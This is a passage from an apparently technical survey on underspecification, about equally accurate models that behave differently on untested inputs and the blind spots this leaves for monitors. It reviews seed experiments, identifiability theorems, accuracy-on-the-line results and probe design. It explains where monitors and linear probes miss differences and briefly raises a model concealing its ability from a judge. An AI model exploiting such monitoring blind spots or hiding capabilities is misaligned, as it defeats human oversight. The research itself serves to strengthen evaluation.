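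This applies to a monitor that reads only the listed metrics and does not read some other quantity, u. Among all models in the class that match a reference model on every listed metric, the difference between the largest and smallest values of u is how far u can vary without changing the monitor's verdict. Model class reliance is the special case where the monitor reads only error and u is a model's reliance on a feature. Fisher and colleagues note that the same approach works for other properties, such as the risk that good models assign to a particular person.

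In the sensor example, the monitor reads outputs on inputs with x2 = x3, so it does not read the output on (0, 1, 0), which equals a. With coefficients between −5 and 5, a can be anywhere from −2 to 5, a range of 7. The output on (1, 2, 4) is 14 − 2a, which can be anywhere from 4 to 18. In general, the range of an output is 7 times the gap between the two sensor readings.

A stricter pass mark barely narrows this range. If the monitor allows the output on (0, 1, 1) to differ from 3 by up to 0.1, the last two coefficients can add up to anything from 2.9 to 3.1. Then a can be as low as −2.1, and the range is 7.1. Requiring an exact match reduces it only to 7. Limiting the coefficients to between −2 and 2 would reduce it to 1, but that limit would be an assumption about the model, not a measurement.

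Adding another metric does not necessarily single out one model either. Marx and colleagues took the COMPAS classifiers within one point of the best accuracy and tried to choose among them by how evenly they performed across ethnic groups, but 102 were also within 1% of the best on this criterion. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that ambiguity and discrepancy vary considerably depending on whether competing models must match on training loss, on how well they rank cases, or on how well their probabilities fit observed frequencies.

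Heilmann and colleagues study federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Two models can have nearly equal average accuracy across the hospitals and still perform very differently at one of them, so they define a separate Rashomon set for each participant.

Genetics provides a real example of the problem with the two sensors. Some genetic variants occur together so often that it is hard to separate their effects using data from one population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of one variant from each cluster of such variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only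 0.135, so a predictor's performance in the first group was a poor guide to its performance in the second.

### Retraining with only the seed changed

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether ordinary training of large networks also produces this variety. They trained the same network several times, in most cases changing only the random seed, and checked that the copies scored about equally on ordinary held-out data. They then ran the copies on stress tests, sets of inputs chosen to test a particular property, such as the ability to recognise objects in blurred pictures.

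Their best-known case is the fifty image classifiers mentioned earlier, all copies of a standard network called ResNet-50. They also trained thirty copies of a larger network, BiT, which started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, on ImageNet, four corrupted versions of ImageNet, and ObjectNet. ImageNet is a standard image-recognition test, and ObjectNet shows objects in more varied settings.

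| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard test, but only about three times as much on pictures with altered brightness. Copies with similar standard scores could therefore differ much more on some kinds of corruption than on others. A copy's rank on the standard test did not reliably predict its rank on the corrupted pictures.

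ResNet-50 copies with similar accuracy on ObjectNet also disagreed on many individual pictures. On average, two copies gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% on the standard test. Some of these disagreements do not affect the score because both labels are wrong, which happens often when accuracy is 26%.

Some variation would appear by chance across so many comparisons, so D'Amour and colleagues compared the ObjectNet results with what they would expect if errors fell at random among the copies. The variation on ObjectNet was clearly larger (p = 0.002), while the variation on the standard test was consistent with chance. Their evidence from medical images was weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked systematic for only one type (p = 0.03).

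The differences can matter socially, as a language example shows. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from different seeds, then trained each copy further in twenty separate runs to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test.

The stress test used sentences about people in various professions. Grammar determines the answer in each sentence, but a stereotype could interfere. For each profession, the researchers measured how much a model's answer changed with the gender of the pronoun, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.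 A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. In the limit of very large networks, two such models with different random first layers have the same test error, but their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. For each model, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and leaves the other's nearly unchanged. A stress test that exposes a weakness in one copy may therefore miss a different weakness in another, so its result applies to the copy tested and not to everything the same training procedure might produce.

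### Arbitrary defects and shared defects

Some failures outside the test set have causes other than underspecification. Some classifiers for skin cancer learned to rely on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps predict the label in both the training and test data, so a model that ignores it may score worse, and every well-trained copy will tend to rely on it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

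In cases of underspecification, the data neither reward the wrong behaviour nor rule it out, so some copies of the model have the defect and others don't. Retraining with new seeds helps to distinguish this from a structural defect, which appears in all the copies to a similar degree.

The remedies also differ. Fixing a structural defect requires different data or accepting a lower score on the existing test. With underspecification, a better model with an equally good score may already be available. D'Amour and colleagues examined networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks relied to varying degrees on the time of day when staff recorded information, and that timing could differ between hospitals. A version trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

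Most failures probably have one part that all copies of a model share and another that varies arbitrarily between them. On pixelated pictures, the fifty ResNet-50 copies lost 56 percentage points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies, so choosing the best copy would recover only a small part of the loss. Agreement among many copies is therefore no evidence that they are free of a shared defect.

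### Whether training reaches these models

One objection is that training might never produce most of the models in a Rashomon set. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Marx and colleagues, who fitted 1,100 classifiers to the COMPAS data with a standard method, varying only how strongly it penalised large coefficients. Among the competing models this produced, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. In their exact search of the whole set, the figures were 44% and 17%.

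In the sensor example, gradient descent keeps the difference d between the last two coefficients at its starting value, so training ends at a = 1.5 + d/2. If both coefficients start between −1 and 1, then d lies between −2 and 2, and a ends between 0.5 and 2.5. Training can therefore produce outputs on (0, 1, 0) that span a range of 2, although the coefficient limits allow a range of 7.

Seed experiments avoid this objection because every model in them comes from an actual training run. A developer could get differences like those between the fifty ResNet-50 copies by rerunning training with a new seed. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a "conservative indicator" because developers also make many other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate and how to set the initial weights. They conjecture that varying these choices would reveal a far larger set of equally good models.

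Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined which random choices matter most. They trained 80 pools of 100 networks on five data sets. Within a pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the units that dropout temporarily switches off during training, or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a given tolerance of the pool's best and measured how often these disagreed.

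Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks near the best score than changing the data order or the dropout pattern did, but the predictions of those networks differed more. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave. A monitor would have a much smaller blind spot with a thousand near-copies than with ten unrelated models.

Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave the same answer to the same input, using four methods that estimate which features contributed most to an answer. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest important features. This suggests that the networks reached the same answer in different ways, although these methods do not establish what a network computes.

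The objection therefore limits what can be concluded from an exact search over a Rashomon set, but the seed experiments show that the problem remains. The models a developer can reach also depend on the search method. The Catalan models came from an optimiser that looked specifically for equal error rates across groups, and a standard training run might not have found them. The seed experiments are also limited, because most of them used image classifiers and other models far smaller than current language models. A later section gives the evidence for current language models.

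### Making equally good models agree

If equally good models disagree, a developer can try to combine them. Breiman recommended aggregating many models, which often improves accuracy and makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the data. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any competing model assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On their test data, this gave higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models or picking one at random.

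Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead edit the models' predictions until they agree. They propose three methods. *Outlier correction* changes labels that the good models on average strongly contradict. *Local patching* adjusts a model's prediction if the model errs mostly in one direction on similar cases. *Pairwise reconciliation* works on two models at a time, in these steps:

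1. Find the two models whose predicted probabilities differ most on validation data, which are cases kept back for this purpose.
2. Collect the cases where one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Check which of the two predicts the true outcomes less well on those cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions towards the outcomes and the average of all the models, and keep the change only if its error falls.
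5. Apply the same shift to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.

The procedure repeats until the models nearly agree or no further change helps. Haghighat and colleagues tested it on 25 good models for each of four data sets, covering income, recidivism, moving house and travel time. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Pairwise reconciliation reduced the disagreement rate by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to a simple average of the models.

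However, making the models agree brought their predictions only slightly closer to the actual outcomes. Haghighat and colleagues also measured the gap between each prediction and the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases, and reconciliation reduced it by only 1.3% to 5.1%. Reconciliation corrects only differences between models, so it misses any bias they all share. Local patching narrowed the gap more, by 6% to 14%, but used alone it lowered accuracy on all four data sets.

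Averaging models has a similar weakness outside the test distribution. D'Amour and colleagues point out that some equally accurate models generalise badly, so an average that includes them may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen model. They recommend adding requirements that the application has, such as insensitivity to the time of day, and choosing a model that meets them. The developer must first know which requirement is missing, and can look for it by finding inputs on which the models disagree.

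If the source of the training data never contains inputs on which the models disagree, validation data from the same source won't either. Two sensor models with a = 0 and a = 5 agree whenever x2 = x3, so pairwise reconciliation on such data would find no disagreement and stop immediately.

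## The view that training leaves mostly similar models

Some researchers expect separate training runs of large networks to produce much the same model, because the runs share data, methods and scale. This is a stronger claim than the objection that training reaches only part of a Rashomon set. If they are right, almost none of the models that people actually train would fall in the blind spot.

Nobody has proved in general that training leaves mostly similar models. The case for this view rests on theorems about language models' internal representations, regularities in how accuracy changes from one data set to another, and measurements of how similar large networks are internally.

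### When equal outputs force equal representations

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) of M numbers, its final internal representation. It also stores a vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and makes the probability that y comes next proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, a single invertible matrix converts one model's representations into the other's. The result covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. The proof is short:

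1. Pick two tokens, A and B. Both models assign the same probabilities, so they assign the same odds of A against B.
2. Take logarithms. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves (g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x).
3. Do this for M pairs of tokens and stack the differences as the rows of two matrices, so that L f(x) = L′ f′(x).
4. Invert L to get f(x) = T f′(x), where T = L⁻¹L′ is the same for every x.

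The inversion works only if the token vectors differ in M independent directions, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Roeder and colleagues call this the *diversity condition*. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-2 easily meets it, since it has about 50,000 tokens and its representations have on the order of thousands of dimensions.

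Suppose two models with M = 2 have the same three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and give the same log-odds for every question. For one question, the log-odds are 3 for "yes" against "no" and 2 for "maybe" against "no". The first model stores these two numbers directly, so f(x) = (3, 2). In the second model, the log-odds for "yes" are the sum of the two components and the log-odds for "maybe" are twice the second component, so f′(x) has to be (2, 1). The same conversion from f(x) to f′(x) works for every question. Without "maybe", the components of f′(x) would only have to add up to 3, so (3, 0) or (−10, 13) would also fit.

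If the theorem applied to real models, a developer could convert any linear probe on the second model into a probe on the first that always gives the same reading, because a probe with weights w reads w·f′(x) = w·T⁻¹f(x). *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have representations of different lengths. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

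Marconato and colleagues show that models with equal outputs can still differ in any part of the representation f(x) that the output layer ignores. Such differences are harmless in an ordinary language model, but some newer designs feed the representation back into the network instead of a chosen word. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that accurate next-token prediction doesn't guarantee how such a model behaves when it runs freely, because its state can drift in the directions the output layer ignores.

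The larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes two models give equal probabilities on every possible input, which leaves no behavioural difference for a monitor to miss. If the models match only on the test inputs, the proof relates their representations only on those inputs. The theorem therefore shows that what a developer learns about the last layer of one model carries over to another that behaves identically, but it can't show that a monitor has no blind spot.

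### When outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal representations depends on how closeness is measured. The usual measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the loss that language models minimise in training. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose representations no linear map can bring close together. In one series, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 units reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the representations never exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

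Two models can be close in KL divergence and still have different representations, because very unlikely tokens hardly affect the divergence. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But the token's log-odds differ by about 6.9 between the models, and each model's representations have to reproduce its log-odds. This is a problem for monitoring, since a developer may care most about rare outputs.

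Nielsen and colleagues found a similar result when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the representations of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another between those of automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity between the representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction, because the outputs were not very close (the KL divergence was about 1.1) and the representations had only two dimensions for ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations, as the view predicts.

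A stricter measure gives a real guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model turns into probabilities, and prove that a small average difference in logits forces the representations to be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee if both models assign every token a probability of at least τ, because then

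(logit distance)² ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ) · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound gives no useful control in practice.

They also tested how this affects probes. They trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of birds along with an attribute such as crest colour, then trained students to imitate only its probabilities for the bird classes. Linear probes recovered the attribute from the teacher's representations 92% of the time. On students that minimised KL divergence, they recovered it only 6% of the time, where chance is about 3%, although these students classified the birds slightly better than the teacher did (93% against 91%). On students that matched the teacher's logits, they recovered it 72% to 75% of the time. A probe that works on a teacher may therefore fail on a student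 that gives the same answers. These were small image models, however, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

Monitors also often read middle layers, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the last layers more linearly related than three earlier ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a looser result for middle layers. If training determines a network's outputs, then its middle-layer representations match across runs up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. This factor is 0 when L = 0 and rises to 0.46 when L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues say the condition on L is hard to test, and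 the theorem assumes perfectly optimised models and unlimited data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) derives a similar near-match for how strongly each earlier token influences a prediction, also under smoothness assumptions.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Defenders of this view need evidence about inputs that differ from the test set, and the best-known comes from *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed systematically. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. For many of these differences, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Neural networks fell on the same line as older methods such as nearest neighbours, and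 changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data only moved a model along it.

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy drops on the new data by a predictable amount. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. The fitted line predicts that a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will score about 81% on CIFAR-10.1, and that a model with 95% will score about 88%. A monitor that reads only a model's CIFAR-10 score could therefore infer its average score on the new photographs.

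Fitting the line requires correct answers for the shifted data, which are often expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this. They measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no correct answers. When accuracy follows a line, agreement also follows one, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore:

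1. run several networks on familiar and on shifted inputs, and record how often each pair agrees on each;
2. fit a line to these agreement rates, and distrust the method if the points scatter widely;
3. use the slope and intercept to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy.

Where the pattern held, the average error was at most 2%. The table gives R², the share of variation that the line explains, for some of the shifts Baek and colleagues tested.

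| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The last row comes from Camelyon17, a data set for detecting breast cancer in tissue images. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Much of this variation remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

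Models with the same familiar score can also vary more than a high R² suggests. Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies, whereas the blind spot concerns models with the *same* score. Suppose the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, the shifted accuracies of models with the same familiar score would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points near 50% accuracy. With an R² of 0.94, which Miller and colleagues found for changed brightness, it would be about 5 points. So the line doesn't contradict the seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, in which copies with nearly equal standard scores had accuracies on pixelated pictures with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

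#### Exceptions to the line

Later work found cases in which higher accuracy on familiar data goes with *lower* accuracy on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the tissue images. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every pretrained network, the classifiers that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed it by sampling too narrow a range of models.

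The pattern was clearest among classifiers deliberately trained to rely on different features. A defender of the view could set those aside because developers seldom train models that way, but the pattern also appeared in the ordinary classifiers and in models trained with standard methods on four of five other data sets.

The explanation is a feature that helps on the training data and misleads elsewhere, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can be enough to reverse the correlation when combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting performance on shifted data fail when subgroups of the data carry strong spurious correlations. When the benchmark split one data set by category instead,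 the agreement method's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.68 to 0.92. The predictions therefore fail in cases like the two sensors, where features coincide in training and separate later.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked their accuracy on seven shifted test sets. After removing the part of each result that accuracy on familiar data predicts, they found no common trend. Doing better than expected on one shifted set went with doing better on another for some models and worse for others. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one data set, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. These correlations compare stages of the same fine-tuning runs, so they are indirect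 evidence about how much finished models differ. A later section covers direct measurements of agreement between retrained language models.

Even a perfect line would predict only average accuracy. If a model does something dangerous on one input in 10,000, its accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points, and an estimate with an error of 2% can't detect a change that small.

### Do large models converge inside?

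*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the boldest version of the view, that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images rather than text. The idea behind testing this, described in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), is to check whether two models place the same items close together. One measure lists each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two lists share. With 1,000 items and k = 10, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance.

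If the hypothesis is right, a developer who finds that requests for help with cyberattacks cluster together in one model can expect a similar cluster in the next. This is weaker than what the identifiability theorem would give, which is that probes carry over between models. As Nielsen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, Huh and colleagues found strong alignment when they compared neighbours but only limited convergence by standard linear measures, and a linear probe depends on linear structure.

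Part of the measured alignment may also be chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this work suggests that larger models may look more alike partly because larger spaces leave more room for accidental correlations. For example, if 100 items have linearly independent representations in 100 dimensions, a linear map can fit them exactly to any 100 targets, even random ones, so a perfect linear fit is not evidence that the models are similar. Roeder and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by reducing each representation to its main components before comparing them.

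*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to two things that always occur together, correlations can't show which one it represents. Two sensor models could respond identically to every input with x2 = x3 while one tracks the first sensor and the other the second. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different kinds of data share structure but finds the Platonic claim unmotivated. It objects that the underlying reality in the hypothesis is a distribution over events, which is not the kind of thing a representation could converge to.

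Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose two models have the same f(x), but the second has g′(y) = −g(y) for every token. Their representations and their token vectors are both perfectly linearly related, but the most likely token in one model is the least likely in the other. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about canonical correlation, a common measure of linear similarity, which can be perfect for both the representations and the token vectors of two models whose outputs differ.

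Nobody would deploy a model with its preferences reversed, but smaller differences are harder to notice. If two 4,000-dimensional representations match in every direction except one, in which they are unrelated, their average canonical correlation is 0.99975. That direction could matter for a rare and dangerous request, which a comparison on 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably not include.

### Models that fail alike

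If training leaves mostly similar models, an expensive audit of one would also reveal a lot about the others, but the models can also share a fault. If every run of the sensor model starts with the last two coefficients equal, every run ends at a = 1.5, and all the trained models give the same output on every input. When x1 is 0, one sensor reads 1, and the other fails and reads 0, the correct output is 3, but every model returns 1.5. The blind spot among these models is empty because it contains only differences between models, yet a monitor that never tests them on such an input will miss the fault in all of them.

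Models that start from the same pretrained network, as many deployed systems do, can remain similar after training. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether agreement between lightly fine-tuned copies of one large model still predicts their accuracy. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their fine-tuning data, they agreed on shifted inputs much more than their accuracy warranted. On corrupted images, accuracy estimates based on agreement were off by an average of 37% of the true value with different data orders and 36% with different subsets. Giving each copy's last layer different random starting weights reduced the error to 15%.

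Excess agreement of this kind implies shared mistakes. If two copies are each right on 70% of inputs but agree on 92%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 22%. A developer who treated their agreement as a sign of reliability would be most confident in these errors. The same risk arises when several language models judge another model's work.

Choosing a different architecture may not make models differ much. Teney and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks and vision transformers, two quite different designs for processing images, fail in similar ways. Using different pretraining data looks more promising, at least for language. In the 2024 experiments, language models pretrained on different text collections and fine-tuned for the same task differed enough that their agreement predicted their accuracy.

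## The view that diverse probes can shrink the blind spot

Models that share a fault give matching results on it, so more checks of the same kind reveal little. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to use probes that read different features. They accept that any practical set of probes will miss some differences between models, but they expect a few well-chosen additions to remove much of the blind spot. Those additions are hard to choose because an evaluator rarely knows in advance which difference to look for.

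### When an added monitor helps

Mahran describes a monitor by how it groups situations, with two situations in the same group if the monitor gives the same reading for both. Several monitors used together group two situations together only if every one of them does. A new monitor therefore improves the set exactly when it separates two situations that all the existing monitors group together. Mahran calls this the *join criterion*, because mathematicians call the combined grouping a join.

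The twenty worked solutions from Mahran's example form a grid, with rows for valid and flawed reasoning and columns for the final answers. The answer-only judge can distinguish the columns but not the rows. The table shows what several additions would contribute.

| Added to the answer-only judge | Groups the addition makes alone | Groups with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A second answer-only judge | 10 | 10 |
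| A check for even answers | 2 | 10 |
| An alarm for flawed solutions ending in 7 | 2 | 11 |
| A reader of the reasoning | 2 | 20 |

The check for even answers and the reader of the reasoning each make only two groups on their own, but adding the reader doubles the number of groups, while adding the check leaves it unchanged. Adding the second judge also leaves it unchanged, even though that judge makes the most distinctions on its own. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether a monitor is worth adding from how it performs on its own.

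Together, the judge and the reader separate all twenty solutions, which neither does alone. Using both matters most for the strongest models, because no single evaluator may be capable enough to check them. A model that answers every solution with a valid one ending in the right digit passes the answer-only judge, but it fails on all ten flawed solutions when both are used. This failure still doesn't show whether the model cannot read the reasoning or is concealing that it can.

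When readings are linear, a new reading helps if and only if it is not a weighted sum of the existing ones, and it then shrinks the null space by exactly one dimension. In the sensor model, suppose the evaluator has tried the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The input (5, 7, 7) is five times the first plus seven times the second, so the evaluator can calculate its output without running the model. No weighted sum of the first two gives (0, 1, 0), so testing that input removes the last undetermined direction.

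### How few readings could be enough

Simple counting gives a lower limit on the number of probes. A set of n yes/no readings can produce at most 2ⁿ patterns of answers. To separate N candidate models, each needs a pattern of its own, so

2ⁿ ≥ N, and therefore n ≥ log₂ N.

Nine yes-or-no readings give 512 possible patterns and ten give 1,024, so separating 1,000 models takes at least ten readings. Choosing each reading based on earlier results doesn't lower this minimum, because nine readings still allow only 512 sequences of results.

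Ten yes-or-no readings can distinguish 1,000 candidate models only if each reading splits the remaining candidates almost in half. If each reading on a fixed list is "yes" for just 10% of the candidates, it supplies at most 0.47 bits of information, and the list needs at least 22 readings. If each reading is "yes" for only one model, the list needs 999.

The limit is low only when there are few candidates. Suppose a model could give either answer to each of a million yes/no questions, independently of its other answers. There are then 2 to the power of 1,000,000 candidates, and separating them takes a million readings, which is no better than asking every question. A small set of probes can succeed only if most of these combinations never occur. If ordinary training does leave mostly similar models, diverse probes also become more useful, because there are fewer candidates to separate.

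### Random directions instead of fixed ones

If the vector of differences between two models' internal numbers lies in the null space of a fixed projection, the projection misses it every time. An evaluator who doesn't know which direction matters can instead choose one at random.

A standard Gaussian direction has coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Along such a direction, the two readings differ by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation d. If the monitor detects only differences larger than d, one random direction misses with probability 0.68, the chance that a normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean. Ten independent directions all miss with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.02. The result depends strongly on the size of the difference:

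| Size of the difference | One direction misses | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| Half the detection threshold | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Equal to the threshold | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Twice the threshold | 0.38 | 0.00007 |

These probabilities are the same whichever way the difference points, so no difference is certain to go undetected. However, they apply only before the evaluator draws the directions. An evaluator who draws ten directions and reuses them has a fixed projection again, and in a layer with 4,000 dimensions, the null space of that projection has 3,990. Drawing new directions for each comparison avoids this.

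Noise is a further problem in large networks. In 4,000 dimensions, a probe along a random unit direction typically picks up only about 1/63 of the length of a given difference. Noise that would hardly affect a probe aligned with the difference can therefore make the difference undetectable to a random probe.

#### The sharp Cramér–Wold theorem

A monitor that reads many inputs compares distributions, and here random directions have a much stronger guarantee. Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that the distributions of all one-dimensional projections of a random vector together determine the distribution of the vector itself. Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford showed in 2007 that far fewer projections are enough. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2025), in *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions*, state the result for two distributions P and Q in two or more dimensions.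 It has two conditions:

- Let mₙ be the average of ‖x‖ⁿ under P, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. Every mₙ is finite, and the sum of mₙ^(−1/n) over all n is infinite.
- P and Q have the same projections along a set of directions with positive measure, meaning that a randomly drawn direction has a positive chance of belonging to the set.

Under these conditions, P = Q. So if P and Q differ and P meets the moment condition, their distributions along a single random direction differ with probability 1.

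The condition on moments rules out distributions with very heavy tails. It holds for Gaussian distributions and for all bounded ones. If no vector is longer than R, then mₙ is at most Rⁿ, so every term of the sum is at least 1/R and the sum is infinite.

Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions*, give a short proof of a closely related result. For each n, the difference between the nth moments of P and Q along a direction is a polynomial in the direction's coordinates. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the projections of P and Q agree on a set of directions with positive measure, all their moments must agree, and well-behaved distributions with the same moments are identical.

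Suppose a monitor reads two internal numbers separately. In both models the numbers are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, but they are independent in one model and have a correlation of 0.5 in the other. The separate readings therefore have the same distributions in both models. Along a direction at an angle θ to the first axis, the variance is 1 in the first model and 1 + 0.5·sin 2θ in the second. These are equal only when θ is a multiple of 90°, so a random direction almost certainly reveals the difference. The second variance is 1.5 at 45°, which is easy to detect, but only 1.017 at 1°, which takes tens of thousands of samples to distinguish from 1.

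The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the projected distributions exactly, and it doesn't specify how many samples are needed. Fraiman and colleagues describe the number of random projections needed for a reliable result as an open question in many applications.

A random direction separates almost any two distributions chosen beforehand, but once a finite list of directions is fixed, there are usually different distributions that match on all of them. A finite list is enough for some restricted families. Fraiman and colleagues report that for elliptical distributions, which include Gaussians, D(D + 1)/2 suitable directions are enough in D dimensions. That is three directions for the example above, but about eight million for a layer of 4,000 numbers.

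Random projections recover only information that the evaluator could have recorded. In the sensor data, where x2 always equals x3, inputs and outputs have the same joint distribution for every value of a, so all their projections match. The evaluator needs a new input, such as three independent random numbers, for which x2 and x3 would almost certainly differ. For a language model, though, nearly every random string is gibberish that no user would send, so evaluators need a better way to search for new inputs.

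### Training candidates to disagree

One way to find informative inputs is to train several models that agree on the known data and disagree elsewhere. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds both label these photographs perfectly, but a single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert shows which is right.

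Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network with several output heads, each of which has to classify the labelled training data correctly.
2. At the same time, penalise statistical dependence between the heads' answers on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
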